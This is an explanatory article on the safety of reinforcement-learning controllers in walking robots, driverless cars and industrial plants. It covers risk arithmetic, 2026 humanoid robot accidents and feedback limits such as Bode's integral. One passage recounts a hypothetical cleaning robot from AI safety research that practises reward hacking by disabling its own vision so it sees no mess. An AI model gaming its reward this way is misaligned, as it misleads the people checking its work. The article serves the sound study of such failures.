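# Reinforcement learning in physical control: why safety concerns grow when agents act directly on the world

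## How reinforcement learning comes to run physical machines

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, that scores each result. Researchers developed it largely on games and simulated worlds, where a program can fail millions of times without damaging equipment or hurting anyone. Engineers have since applied it to physical machines, including walking robots, driverless cars, heating networks and distillation columns. This raised the concern that a method built on trial and error may be harder to trust when its errors affect real objects and people. How far that concern applies to a given machine depends a good deal on how the learned controller came to run it and whether the controller was still learning when it was installed.

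### Learning to walk by trial and reward

A two-legged robot learning to walk is always in some state, which covers its joint angles, its speed, the tilt of its torso and whether each foot touches the ground. A controller picks an action, for instance a torque for every joint motor. Physics then carries the robot into a new state, a step called a transition. Because floors are uneven and motors imprecise, the same action in the same state can lead to different results. The theory describes a transition by a probability, p(s′ | s, a), which is the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. After each step the learner receives a reward r, calculated with a formula that the designers wrote. The policy, written π, is the learned rule that maps sensor readings to motor actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights.

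Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ], summed over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

E is the average over all the ways an attempt could go. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks a reward the later it arrives. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. If the robot acts fifty times a second, 100 steps is two seconds, long enough to connect a badly placed foot with the fall that follows. The same value would be far too short-sighted for some slower systems. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, describe a factory heating network controlled by a policy that acts every three minutes. A day is 480 steps, so at γ = 0.99 a saving one day away would count less than one percent as much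 as a saving now. The researchers name the discount factor among the likely reasons their policy failed to exploit swings in electricity prices.

Designers specify what counts as walking entirely through the reward. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the robotics company Figure AI, describes one such reward. The robot earned reward for following recorded human walking trajectories, keeping to the commanded speed, saving power and staying robust against shoves and rough terrain. The company included the human trajectories because a policy trained only on the other terms might learn a gait that no person would recognise.

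At first, the network's outputs are close to random and the robot falls over. It improves through exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. In one common family of methods, the policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and training samples actions from those probabilities. When a sampled action leads to a higher return than expected, the update shifts the network's weights to make that action more likely next time. Researchers call these methods model-free because the update needs only samples of what happened, not equations for how the robot moves.

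Exploration can make performance worse during training, even in a simple problem. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) trained a program to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart. The program took random actions with a fixed probability. Its performance fluctuated during training and at times got worse before it improved. They describe the model-free methods best suited to control as needing extremely large amounts of data and offering no safety guarantee.

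When the walking robot falls, the attempt ends and the simulator stands it up again. An episode is one bounded attempt, and a reset is the return to a starting state. Figure AI gathered years of practice in a few hours by running thousands of simulated robots in parallel, which is possible only because a reset in software takes almost no effort. A heating network runs continuously, with no fall to end an episode and no reset. Lademann and colleagues describe training on seven-day episodes, with storage temperatures drawn from preset ranges. In the real factory, each experiment had to begin from whatever temperatures the tanks had at the time.

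### The controllers that came before

Control engineers used feedback to run machines long before reinforcement learning existed. They call the physical system they control the plant, whether it is a chemical factory or a knee joint. They call the loop closed when each action changes what the controller observes next.

Their standard tool is the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. It starts from the error e, the difference between the value the engineer wants (the set-point) and the value the sensor measures, and computes its output u as

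u(t) = K [ e(t) + (1/T_i) ∫ e dτ + T_d de/dt ].

Suppose the robot's knee should bend to 30 degrees but is at 25. The proportional term pushes in proportion to the five missing degrees. The integral term adds up persistent error, so a steady load, such as the robot's own weight, does not leave the knee permanently short of its target. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and reduces the push before the knee overshoots. An engineer has three numbers to tune, K, T_i and T_d, and can explain what each one does. Åström and Hägglund (2019) found such controllers in phones, cars, heating systems and machine tools, and made an educated guess that billions of loops are installed each year.

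Engineers use model predictive control for systems that are harder to control. The controller uses a mathematical model of the system to search for the best sequence of actions over the next stretch of time, carries out only the first action, and then searches again from the new state. Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, walked this way for years. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains that the approach works well when the controller's model behaves like the physical system.

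People turn to a learned policy where these tools fall short. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) lists the limits of predictive control in the chemical and process industries: heavy computation when the choices are discrete, difficulty in expressing uncertainty, and strongly nonlinear models that are hard to optimise. A trained network does not have to search for an action while it runs. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), a learned policy drives the Spot robot at over 5.2 metres per second, more than three times the top speed of its default controller.

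Operators at a Japanese synthetic-rubber plant were adjusting two valves on a distillation column about every fifteen minutes because conventional automation had never managed the job. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the control-systems vendor Yokogawa, quotes Yoshiro Sakura, who manages production technology at the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials. He says the company deliberately left alone the control loops that already worked.

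Even "model-free" reinforcement learning depends on a model when the policy trains in a simulator, because the simulator is a model. The team behind the Darmstadt heating network had to model both its physical components and the logic of its local controllers. Engineers who use a learned policy do give up a body of theory, since control theory offers ways to prove that a loop will settle down and stay within limits. Schoellig and colleagues credit model-free reinforcement learning with no such guarantee of its own. Many designs therefore combine reinforcement learning with control theory. According to Boston Dynamics' *Reinforcement Learning with Spot*, Spot's software has used reinforcement learning together with model predictive control since release 4.0.

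### From simulator to machine and back

Engineers usually train the policy in a simulator of the physical system it will control, then freeze its weights. They install the policy on the machine, record what it does, and use the records to improve the simulator or the training data. Then they train a new version and replace the old one with it.

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes a simple form of this cycle without the simulator. The first policy, π₀, trains on logs from the plant's previous controller, whether human or machine. It then runs for a set number of steps while the system records every state, action and reward. The next policy, π₁, trains on those records before running in turn, and the cycle repeats. Each policy stays fixed while it runs, so all learning happens between rounds.

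Simulators are never exact, so Figure AI gave each of its thousands of virtual robots slightly different physical properties. This technique, called domain randomisation, was meant to let the network handle the real robot as one more variant.

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis, gave a fuller picture of the cycle in December 2025, in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. It builds three systems from one large model. The Driver turns sensor data into a path for the car. The Simulator produces traffic scenes for the Driver to act in, and the Critic examines driving and picks out what was poor. For each of them Waymo first trains a large "teacher" model and then a smaller "student" that reproduces the teacher's behaviour cheaply. The student version of the Driver is the one that fits in a car. (The name Critic invites a mix-up. In the research literature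 a critic is the part of a learning algorithm that estimates future return, while Waymo's Critic is an evaluation system that also reads the logs of real trips.)

Waymo uses reinforcement learning in what it calls the inner loop. The Driver acts in the Simulator, where a crash causes no physical damage, and improves in response to the rewards or penalties it receives.

The outer loop starts with records of autonomous trips on the road, in which the Critic flags driving that could have been better. Waymo generates better alternatives and adds them to the training data. The revised Driver then goes back into the Simulator, where the Critic checks that the fault is fixed. Waymo deploys it to the cars only after using its safety framework to confirm the "absence of unreasonable risk". A separate onboard validation layer also checks each path the Driver proposes.

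In this scheme, a car on a public street never tries an odd manoeuvre to find out what reward it brings, and a taxi that brakes too late at one junction does not change its own policy before the next. The fleet learns from the road between versions, through the outer loop, which feeds back the experience the cars gather when fully in charge. Waymo insists that no amount of simulation replaces this experience. The company also long relied on recordings of human driving to train the Driver, and it gives no figure for how much of the Driver's skill comes from these recordings and how much from reinforcement learning.

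A later post, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), explains why the inner loop needs a simulator in which traffic reacts to the Driver. Replaying a recording is easier, but the other cars only repeat what they did on the day. If the Driver brakes, the car behind carries on as though nothing had happened, so a learner cannot discover the consequences of its actions. Waymo therefore simulates in a closed loop. The generative simulator that Waymo (2026) presented in February can also rerun an event with a different choice, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it had yielded.

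### What "learning" means on a given machine

News reports use "reinforcement learning controls the machine" for arrangements that have little in common as far as risk goes.

One approach is to learn on the machine itself, so the weights change while it runs and exploratory actions go to real motors. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a rig in which a camera watches a video game on a screen and a robot works a real joystick. The rig ran learning experiments for weeks without a mechanical failure. Little was at risk beyond the joystick, so the result shows that the method is feasible but gives little evidence about heavier machinery. They concluded that robots need to keep adapting on the device, because they found that even small differences between training conditions and conditions of use could badly degrade a policy.

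More often, the machine runs a policy that was trained in simulation and then frozen. Figure AI showed ten robots walking with the same network, with no adjustments for individual robots. Such a robot can still fall in situations its training covered poorly, but it will not try unsteady movements to learn from the results. Freezing the policy also helps testers, because the robot runs the same version they examined.

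In a set-point arrangement, the policy chooses targets and another controller operates the actuators to reach them. In the Darmstadt heating network, for example, the policy selects one of three settings every three minutes for each of four components: two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a storage tank. That makes 81 possible combinations. The existing local controllers still sequence the pumps and valves and hold the temperatures, and the old rule-based controller takes over if the buffer tank leaves its permitted range.

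These arrangements overlap, which causes much of the confusion. A policy can be frozen, which limits when it learns, and also confined to set-points, which limits how directly it controls the machine. The Darmstadt policy is both, and its developers list learning during operation as future work. Even Figure AI's network, which looks like direct control, sends its commands through a conventional torque loop that runs about a thousand times a second. For any machine in the news, it helps to ask whether the network's weights change during operation and what lies between the network and the motor.

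A single installation can also move from one arrangement to another. At the ENEOS plant, the policy first trained on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months it only recommended valve settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted into the control system by hand. It then received direct control of the two valves, within fixed limits. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a revised version that drew on data about the earlier one's behavior went into service in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown.

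### Where learned policies run

Reinforcement learning is furthest along in legged robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2025) graded the field on a scale from 0, for work tested only in simulation, to 5, for use in commercial products. They cited four-legged robots from ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics as production systems with learned locomotion. They attribute this to the physics of moving over ground, which is comparatively stable and easy to simulate, so policies transfer well from simulator to robot. Progress has been slower in handling varied objects.

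*Robot dog can climb stairs, navigate a forest and bound over logs* (Hughes-Castleberry, 2026) described a four-legged robot that copes with changing terrain by drawing on two gaits it had already learned. According to *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (Humanoids Daily, 2026), the company Skild AI reported that robots played soccer in the real world after training on drills based on human movement and then on more than 140 years of simulated play against themselves.

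Waymo describes a commercial service whose Driver trains partly by reinforcement learning, so Tang and colleagues' judgment that the method remained limited to simulation or tightly confined cases for city driving is out of date. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) covers a second developer, Waabi, that also trains in a simulated world.

There are fewer examples from industrial plants. The ENEOS column has run under its policy for more than four years, but Lademann and colleagues found that most studies of industrial energy systems had been done only in simulation. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, cited in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives a more unusual example from fusion research. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields.

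### An early list of the difficulties

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues drew up their list in 2019, when successes outside the simulator were few. They wanted to explain why methods that beat people at games made such slow headway elsewhere, and they named nine differences between research tasks and real systems:

1. The learner may have only fixed logs from some other controller.
2. Learning on the real system has to make do with few samples.
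3. States and actions are numerous and continuous.
4. Some safety limits must hold always, or almost always.
5. Sensors show only part of the state, and the plant changes with time.
6. The reward may be unstated, may combine conflicting goals, or may have to account for risk.
7. Operators want to understand what the policy does.
8. The policy must compute its answer as fast as the plant needs it.
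9. Sensors, actuators and rewards can lag, sometimes by unknown amounts.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues based their list partly on the premise that a good simulator is rarely available, and inferred that all the acting and exploring would have to take place on the real system. Companies have since built simulators for walking robots and cars that are good enough to move the exploring off the hardware. Good simulators are still hard to build for industrial plants, because a faithful model takes a great deal of work and manufacturers often keep the details of their local controllers secret.

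Several other problems recurred almost unchanged in Darmstadt seven years later. Three temperature sensors per tank were not enough to determine how much heat the tank held. Reducing cost conflicted with security of supply, and someone had to choose how to weight them. The policy also kept the second heat and power unit off the entire time while repeatedly switching the storage tank between charging and discharging. This was so unlike the familiar rules that Lademann and colleagues thought the system might lose its operators' acceptance.

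## What makes a failure in the physical world more serious

Three years before Dulac-Arnold and colleagues drew up their list, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley addressed the safety side of the same concern in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poorly designed machine-learning systems. Public discussion at the time focused on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. The researchers thought such scenarios invited imprecise speculation, and built their paper around a fictional office-cleaning robot.

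A cleaning robot can go wrong in five ways. It may knock over a vase because the quickest route runs through it, a side effect that nobody thought to penalise. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision, which researchers call reward hacking. It may throw out someone's phone with the sweet wrappers, because people can check its choices only now and then. While exploring, it may push a wet mop into an electrical socket. And habits that worked in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. Only the last two are problems of the learning process; a robot that had learned to maximise its reward perfectly would still knock over the vase, because its reward includes no penalty for doing so.

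Amodei and colleagues expected three trends to make such problems worse: reinforcement learning, more complex agents and surroundings, and growing autonomy. They illustrated the third by contrasting software that only recommends something to a person with machines that control industrial processes, which can cause harm that people may be unable to correct. The contrast is between advice and action, not between software and machinery, and this matters for the hard cases below.

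The paper's examples are imagined, and its argument rests on their plausibility, but its list of problems has lasted. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark, and a textbook chapter, artint.info's *Social Impact*, retells the five problems with a delivery robot that might throw coffee while exploring. The list doesn't provide a way to compare the severity of failures, such as a broken vase and a broken leg, but safety engineers already had a way to do this.

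### Hazard, exposure, harm, severity and risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm. The International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary (IEC, 2013) lists crushing, electric shock and drowning hazards as examples. A robot's swinging leg is a hazard even when no one is near it. Exposure means that a person or something valuable is within the hazard's reach. Harm is the damage that results. An older machinery standard (ISO, 1999) defines it as physical injury or damage to health or property. Severity is how bad the harm is. OPSS, the British product-safety office, grades it partly by whether and how far an injured person can recover.

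Risk, as IEC defines it, is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the two for each possible outcome and add up the results:

R = Σ p_i × s_i

Here p_i is the probability of outcome i over some period, and s_i is its severity on a common scale. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the main machinery standard, estimates risk from severity, exposure and the frequency of hazardous events. In effect, it splits p_i into how often the machine does something dangerous and how often someone is in the way when it does.

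The formula separates how often a machine fails from how much harm each failure does, which people often confuse. For example, a laboratory robot that falls onto a mat ten times a day and does one euro's worth of damage each time causes 3,650 euros of damage a year. A robot in a shopping centre might fall only once a year. If one fall in five hits somebody, at an average cost of 20,000 euros, its yearly risk is 4,000 euros, slightly more than the laboratory robot's, even though it falls 3,650 times less often.

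A sum of this kind can give the same score to a small loss that is certain and to a tiny chance of a death, though many people would refuse to treat these as equal. Designers who share that view can separately limit the probability of the worst outcomes, whatever the total.

### How often is one in a million?

Suppose a driving policy makes ten decisions a second, and one decision in a million is a harmful error. That sounds like a very good driver. Ten decisions a second is 36,000 an hour, and

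36,000 × 0.000001 = 0.036 harmful errors an hour,

or one in about 28 hours. In a video game, an error every 28 hours costs one lost attempt. In a car, someone who travels for an hour a day would meet a harmful error about once a month, which no passenger would accept. With a thousand such cars on the road at once, there would be one every 100 seconds.

How often the same error rate leads to a harmful error depends on how often the policy acts. The Darmstadt heating policy acts every three minutes, so at one harmful error per million decisions it would go wrong once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. A walking robot that acts fifty times a second would go wrong every five and a half hours. A figure for accuracy per decision is therefore nearly meaningless without the number of decisions the policy makes per hour. To reach one harmful error per million hours, the driving policy could make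 only one such error in 36 billion decisions.

Real driving does not fit well with the arithmetic's assumptions that each decision is independent and every harmful error is final. A policy that brakes too lightly for a tenth of a second can often brake harder in the next tenth. But a policy that misreads a scene will probably misread it again a moment later, so errors come in runs, which are harder to correct than a single error. How much the next decision can correct depends on the plant, the physical system being controlled.

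### The claim as an argument

The claim that safety concerns grow when learned controllers act directly on the world depends on five premises, and it needs a more specific version of each than the wording suggests.

1. *Physical plants amplify errors through feedback.* The premise must show that deviations on the plant in question outgrow the corrections. A closed loop alone proves nothing, since feedback is also how a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature.
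2. *Some outcomes cannot be undone.* Here one must show that the policy can actually bring such an outcome about with the control authority it has. A policy that picks one of three approved settings may be unable to.
3. *Training conditions differ from the world.* They always do. What matters is whether the difference leads to harmful actions or only to clumsy and wasteful ones.
4. *The relevant failure rates are too low to measure beforehand.* This requires a tolerable rate below anything that an affordable amount of testing could confirm. For the caged laboratory robot, which may fall every day, the premise is false.
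5. *Safeguards hold only under assumptions.* The assumptions must be liable to break in the same situations in which the policy fails. A backup that fails independently, one time in a thousand, still cuts the risk a thousandfold.

Feedback and irreversibility make a failure worse, and a mismatch between training and use makes failures more frequent. Failure rates that cannot be tested and safeguards that work only under certain conditions leave engineers unsure how large the risk is and how much of it they have removed. This uncertainty does not make failures worse or more frequent, but it is a reason for concern even when the risk turns out to be small.

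The argument also needs the premise, which people seldom state, that somebody or something valuable is exposed to the failure. The other five premises could all hold for a robot on an empty test field without implying that its failure would cause harm.

How well the premises support the claim also depends on what the machine is compared with. They support it strongly when a policy in a car is compared with a policy in a game. They support it much less when a learned policy is compared with a human driver in the same car, because the car is as heavy and the harm from a collision as permanent whoever is driving. Only the premises about training, testing and safeguards can then count against the learned policy, and only if it does worse on these points than the human driver. Someone could therefore accept all five premises and still prefer the learned driver. Much of the disagreement over driverless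 cars comes from people who argue from the first comparison but draw conclusions about the second.

### Where the line between physical and digital fails

The formula for risk does not distinguish physical failures from other kinds. If a software agent deletes a hospital's patient records and then the backups, nobody can restore the records, and a patient may be given a drug that the lost file would have ruled out. By contrast, a two-kilogram robot arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second inside a locked cage has a kinetic energy (½mv²) of about 0.06 joules, roughly what an apple gains in falling six centimetres. The arm could hardly hurt anyone, even if the cage were open.

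Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent with a single button that cuts the electricity to a million houses, so a digital command would cause physical damage. They use the example to test "empowerment", a measure of how precisely an agent controls its surroundings. The button counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not, yet the consequences of pressing it are enormous. A controller with very few options can therefore still be dangerous.

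Four properties distinguish these cases by seriousness better than the word "physical" does. The first is the energy the machine can release into a body or a building, as motion, heat, pressure or electric current. A 1,500-kilogram car at 50 kilometres an hour carries about 145,000 joules, more than two million times as much as the caged arm. The second is the number of bystanders within reach and whether they know they are exposed. The third is the time available to intervene, because a person who needs a second to notice a fault cannot stop a movement that lasts half a second. The fourth is the number of copies, because a thousand machines running the same frozen policy all have the same mistake.

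| Case | Energy | Bystanders | Time to intervene | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow arm in a cage | Very low | None | Ample | Few |
| Factory heating network | High, mostly stored heat | Few, trained staff | Minutes or longer | One |
| Humanoid robot at a public show | Moderate | Many, including children | Often under a second | Many of one model, with varying software |
| Driverless car | High | Many | Seconds or less | A whole fleet |
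| Software agent that deletes records | None of its own | Everyone who relies on the records | Almost none, unless a person must approve | As many as the operator starts |

The bottom row doesn't fit well with any list of factors that starts with energy, because deleting records releases none. The deletion is serious because nobody can recover the records. Energy is a good guide to bodily injury but a poor one to harm in general.

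### The case that software agents are the greater worry

One could even argue that a fallible learner is safer in a physical machine than in software. Robots act more slowly, and a faulty one has to travel to do damage somewhere else, while a faulty software agent can send the same bad command to a thousand accounts in a second. People can see a robot fall over, whereas a corrupted database may go unnoticed for months. Machines also come under safety standards that engineers have refined for decades, which require a risk assessment before use. Cost and fragility also limit the use of the newest robots. Fortune (2026) quotes a specialist who describes humanoids as expensive to produce, fragile in operation and dependent on highly structured environments.

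Much of this is right for industrial plants. The Darmstadt network is slow, stays in one place, and has an older controller ready to take over. But the argument that harm stays local is weaker when many machines run the same policy, because a thousand of them can share a fault across many cities, even if each harms only people nearby. Some robots are also fast. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, the winner of the large-robot 100-metre final finished in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record, according to Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026). At that average speed, each kilogram of the robot has about 67 joules of kinetic energy, roughly two thousand times as much as a kilogram of the caged arm.

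The claim of better regulation is weakest for robots that operate among the public. Factories traditionally kept strong robots away from people. Humanoids often work near people with no physical separation, and China published its first national standard system for them only in late February 2026 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology. ISO's draft machinery standard also leaves out damage to property and the environment. The opposing view therefore gives good reason to worry about software agents, but little reason to worry less about fast robots in crowds.

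### What the humanoid accidents of 2026 are evidence of

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the abdomen during a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a G1, made by Unitree. According to the entry, there were no clear barriers, and nobody had established the exact cause. The boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, judged that the robot was apparently running a programmed sequence and the boy had come within its range. If so, the robot performed the kick correctly, and the failure was in letting the boy get too close.

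A worse injury happened in November 2025 but became widely known in August. At a science museum in Xiangyang, a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. A machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), attributes the harm to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior". But local officials told Chinese reporters that staff were testing the robot and misjudged the safe distance, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026).

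The girl's mother, who had watched the museum's video recordings, told 紫牛新闻, the *Yangtse Evening Post*'s news service, that the robot approached the children under staff control, took two steps and spun with its leg raised (*5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落*, 2026). She said the family had repeatedly asked for the operating logs and the operator's training records, but nobody had produced them. Without the logs, an outsider cannot tell whether a person, a script or a learned policy started the kick.

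An accident involving a learned policy may have been caused by hardware, an operator or a scripted motion rather than by reinforcement learning. To blame the learning, an investigator has to show that a policy trained by reinforcement learning was controlling the motors at the time, that the movement departed from what the operator or script had specified, and that the sensors and motors were working. The second condition is easy to overlook. For example, a learned policy may keep a robot perfectly balanced while the robot performs a scripted kick that injures someone.

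The rule does not excuse the people who put the robot there. A *China Newsweek* report carried by 凤凰网's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) describes another accident, in Chengdu in February 2026, when a humanoid left its planned path and knocked down an elderly spectator. The shows in Urumqi and Chengdu had no physical barrier, and the girl's mother said there was none in Xiangyang either. A park manager told the magazine that anyone could easily learn to operate such a robot by remote control, and that the industry had no common safety standard. The accidents are good evidence that operators exposed spectators to moving machines, but they tell us little about how those machines had learned to move.

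The crashes in Beijing are more likely to have been control failures. Yicai Global reported that some robots at the August games could not brake after their races and hit the safety wall, throwing sparks. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) described a video of one such crash in practice. The robot hit a padded wall at speed, staggered backwards and fell, and sparks showered from its hip. Futurism, which published the article, could not independently confirm that the video was genuine.

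Either a policy that had learned to sprint but never properly learned to stop, or a motor too weak to slow the robot in the space available, would explain what happened. Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the centre that built the winning sprinter, told Yicai that motion control becomes extremely challenging at very high speeds. A Unitree engineer, discussing the obstacle races, listed motion control, perception, decision-making and hardware reliability as challenges. *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that one of the centre's team leaders said the team trains its robots on human motion data. Those robots therefore probably use learned control, but this doesn't establish which part failed in any crash.

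The videos also can't show how often such crashes happen, because spectators film the spectacular failures. *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026) reports that 2,056 robots took part in 1,301 matches at the games. Neither Yicai nor Landymore mentions an injury to a person. A sprinting robot carries far more energy than one kicking on the spot, but the sprinting robot in Beijing ran into padding, whereas a child was standing in the way of the kicking robot in Urumqi.

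## Feedback and the growth of small errors

A robot that falls over has usually made a small error and failed to correct it in time. The argument's first premise is that physical systems amplify such errors. Whether a given system does depends on how fast errors grow, how quickly the controller responds and how hard the motors can push.

### Two meanings of feedback

In machine learning, "feedback" often means the reward, which guides changes to the policy's weights during training. Control engineers use the word for the closed loop in which a controller's measurements depend on its earlier actions. This loop continues for as long as the machine runs, even if the policy is not learning. A policy with frozen weights receives no reward, but each torque it applies to a robot's knee changes the joint angle it reads a fiftieth of a second later.

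Feedback in the engineers' sense can remove errors that nobody predicted. Suppose a shower is 10 degrees too cold and someone adjusts the tap every few seconds. Let x_k be the error at step k, and let each correction be K times the error the person feels:

x_{k+1} = x_k − K x_k

With K = 1 the error disappears in one step, and with K = 0.5 it halves with each step. The person doesn't need to know why the water was cold.

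Now suppose the water takes one step to travel from the tap to the shower head, so the person reacts to a temperature that is out of date:

x_{k+1} = x_k − K x_{k−1}

With K = 1, the error now cycles forever through −10, 0, 10, 10, 0, −10. With K above 1, the swings grow. If nobody had touched the tap, the water would have stayed 10 degrees too cold, so the loop itself caused the overheating. Lowering K to 0.25 removes the error with or without the delay, though more slowly than K = 1 does when there is no delay.

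### How fast a small error grows

A shower left alone does not make its own errors worse. An unstable plant does: its small deviations grow by themselves unless a controller corrects them. The simplest mathematical example is

ẋ = γx + u, with |u| ≤ U.

Here x is the plant's deviation from where it should be, ẋ is the deviation's rate of change, u is the controller's correction, and U is the strongest correction available. The growth rate γ is unrelated to the discount factor used in training, which is also written γ.

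With no correction, the deviation after t seconds is x(0)e^{γt}, so it doubles every 0.69/γ seconds. If sensing, computing and moving the actuator take τ seconds, the deviation grows by a factor of e^{γτ} before any correction arrives. The instability increases the deviation at a rate of γ|x|, and the controller can reduce it at a rate of at most U, so once |x| reaches U/γ, even the strongest correction cannot shrink it. This limit depends on the plant and its actuators, so training cannot change it. It is the boundary of this plant's recoverable set, the states from which some sequence of actions still avoids failure.

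The table compares two imaginary plants with the same delay of 20 milliseconds and the same maximum correction of one metre per second.

| | Fast plant | Slow plant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate γ | 100 per second | 0.1 per second |
| Time for an error to double | 7 milliseconds | 7 seconds |
| Growth during the delay | 7.4-fold | 0.2 percent |
| Error at which recovery becomes impossible (U/γ) | 1 centimetre | 10 metres |
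| Largest recoverable error at the start of the delay | 1.4 millimetres | Just under 10 metres |

A person who takes a second to react could manage the slow plant, where an error grows by about a tenth in that time, but not the fast plant, where it would double 144 times. A controller whose correction is just a multiple of the last available reading can stabilise the plant only when the delay τ is shorter than 1/γ, which is 10 milliseconds for the fast plant. With the 20-millisecond delay in the table, no multiple would work.

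Growth rates differ just as widely among real machines. A standing humanoid behaves roughly like a pole balanced on its end, whose lean grows at a rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the height of the mass. At a height of 0.9 metres, the rate is about 3.3 per second, so a lean doubles in about a fifth of a second. A policy that acts fifty times a second makes about ten decisions in that time.

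A car pointing one degree off course on a straight road at 20 metres per second drifts sideways by about 35 centimetres every second. This error grows steadily rather than doubling repeatedly, so ordinary steering corrects it easily. In a factory heating network, errors usually take minutes or hours to matter. The premise that small errors amplify is therefore much stronger for legged robots than for factory heating networks.

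### Bode's sensitivity integral

A cleverer controller can use the available time and force better, but a theorem limits what it can gain. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, published it in 1945 for feedback amplifiers. It concerns the sensitivity S(jω), which compares how strongly a disturbance of frequency ω affects the plant with the loop closed and with the loop open. If |S| is 0.1, feedback cuts the disturbance to a tenth. If |S| is 2, feedback doubles it. The theorem states that

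∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(p_i).

The p_i are the unstable poles of the open loop, which are the growth rates of its unstable modes. The scalar plant above has one unstable pole, γ, so the right-hand side is πγ with a stabilising controller that adds no unstable poles of its own. If the plant and controller are both stable, the right-hand side is zero.

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where feedback amplifies them. In a stable plant the two areas must cancel, so any improvement at some frequencies brings an equal deterioration at others. In an unstable plant the deterioration must exceed the improvement, by an amount that grows with the speed of the instability.

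*What's New is What's Old*, a tutorial for spacecraft engineers by Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, works through a stable example, the controller of a reaction wheel (a spinning wheel that turns a satellite). The tutorial varies the controller's response speed from 50 to 150 percent of its design value. Faster versions suppress slow disturbances such as friction better, but the worst amplification, at somewhat higher frequencies, rises from 1.34 to 3.29. It already reaches 2.43 at 125 percent, although the usual measures of stability still look reasonable. Engineers call this trade-off the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it somewhere else.

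Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* states the theorem for linear loops with one input and one output, whose properties stay constant over time and whose response falls off quickly enough at high frequencies. The closed loop must also be stable. Other researchers have extended the theorem to loops with delays and to loops with several inputs and outputs.

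The theorem does not directly cover a learned policy, because a neural network is not linear. Near a steady operating point, however, a smooth policy responds to small deviations almost as a linear controller would, so the trade-off applies there regardless of how the controller was designed. If the simulator includes slow pushes but not the faster vibrations the machine will also face, a policy may earn its reward by suppressing the pushes in a way that amplifies the vibrations, and its training score will not show this.

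### Stein's warning about unstable plants

In a 1989 lecture, *Respect the Unstable* (published as Stein, 2003), the Honeywell engineer Gunter Stein used Bode's theorem to criticise his own profession. He thought control engineers had come to value abstract mathematics over physical consequences while society was trusting them with more and more dangerous machines.

Stein compared designing a controller to digging a ditch. The quantity in Bode's integral is dirt, which a designer can move from one frequency to another but never get rid of. In theory, a designer could spread the dirt so thinly over infinitely many frequencies that it does no harm. But real sensors, computers and actuators respond predictably only up to some frequency, which Stein called the available bandwidth, and all the dirt has to fit below it.

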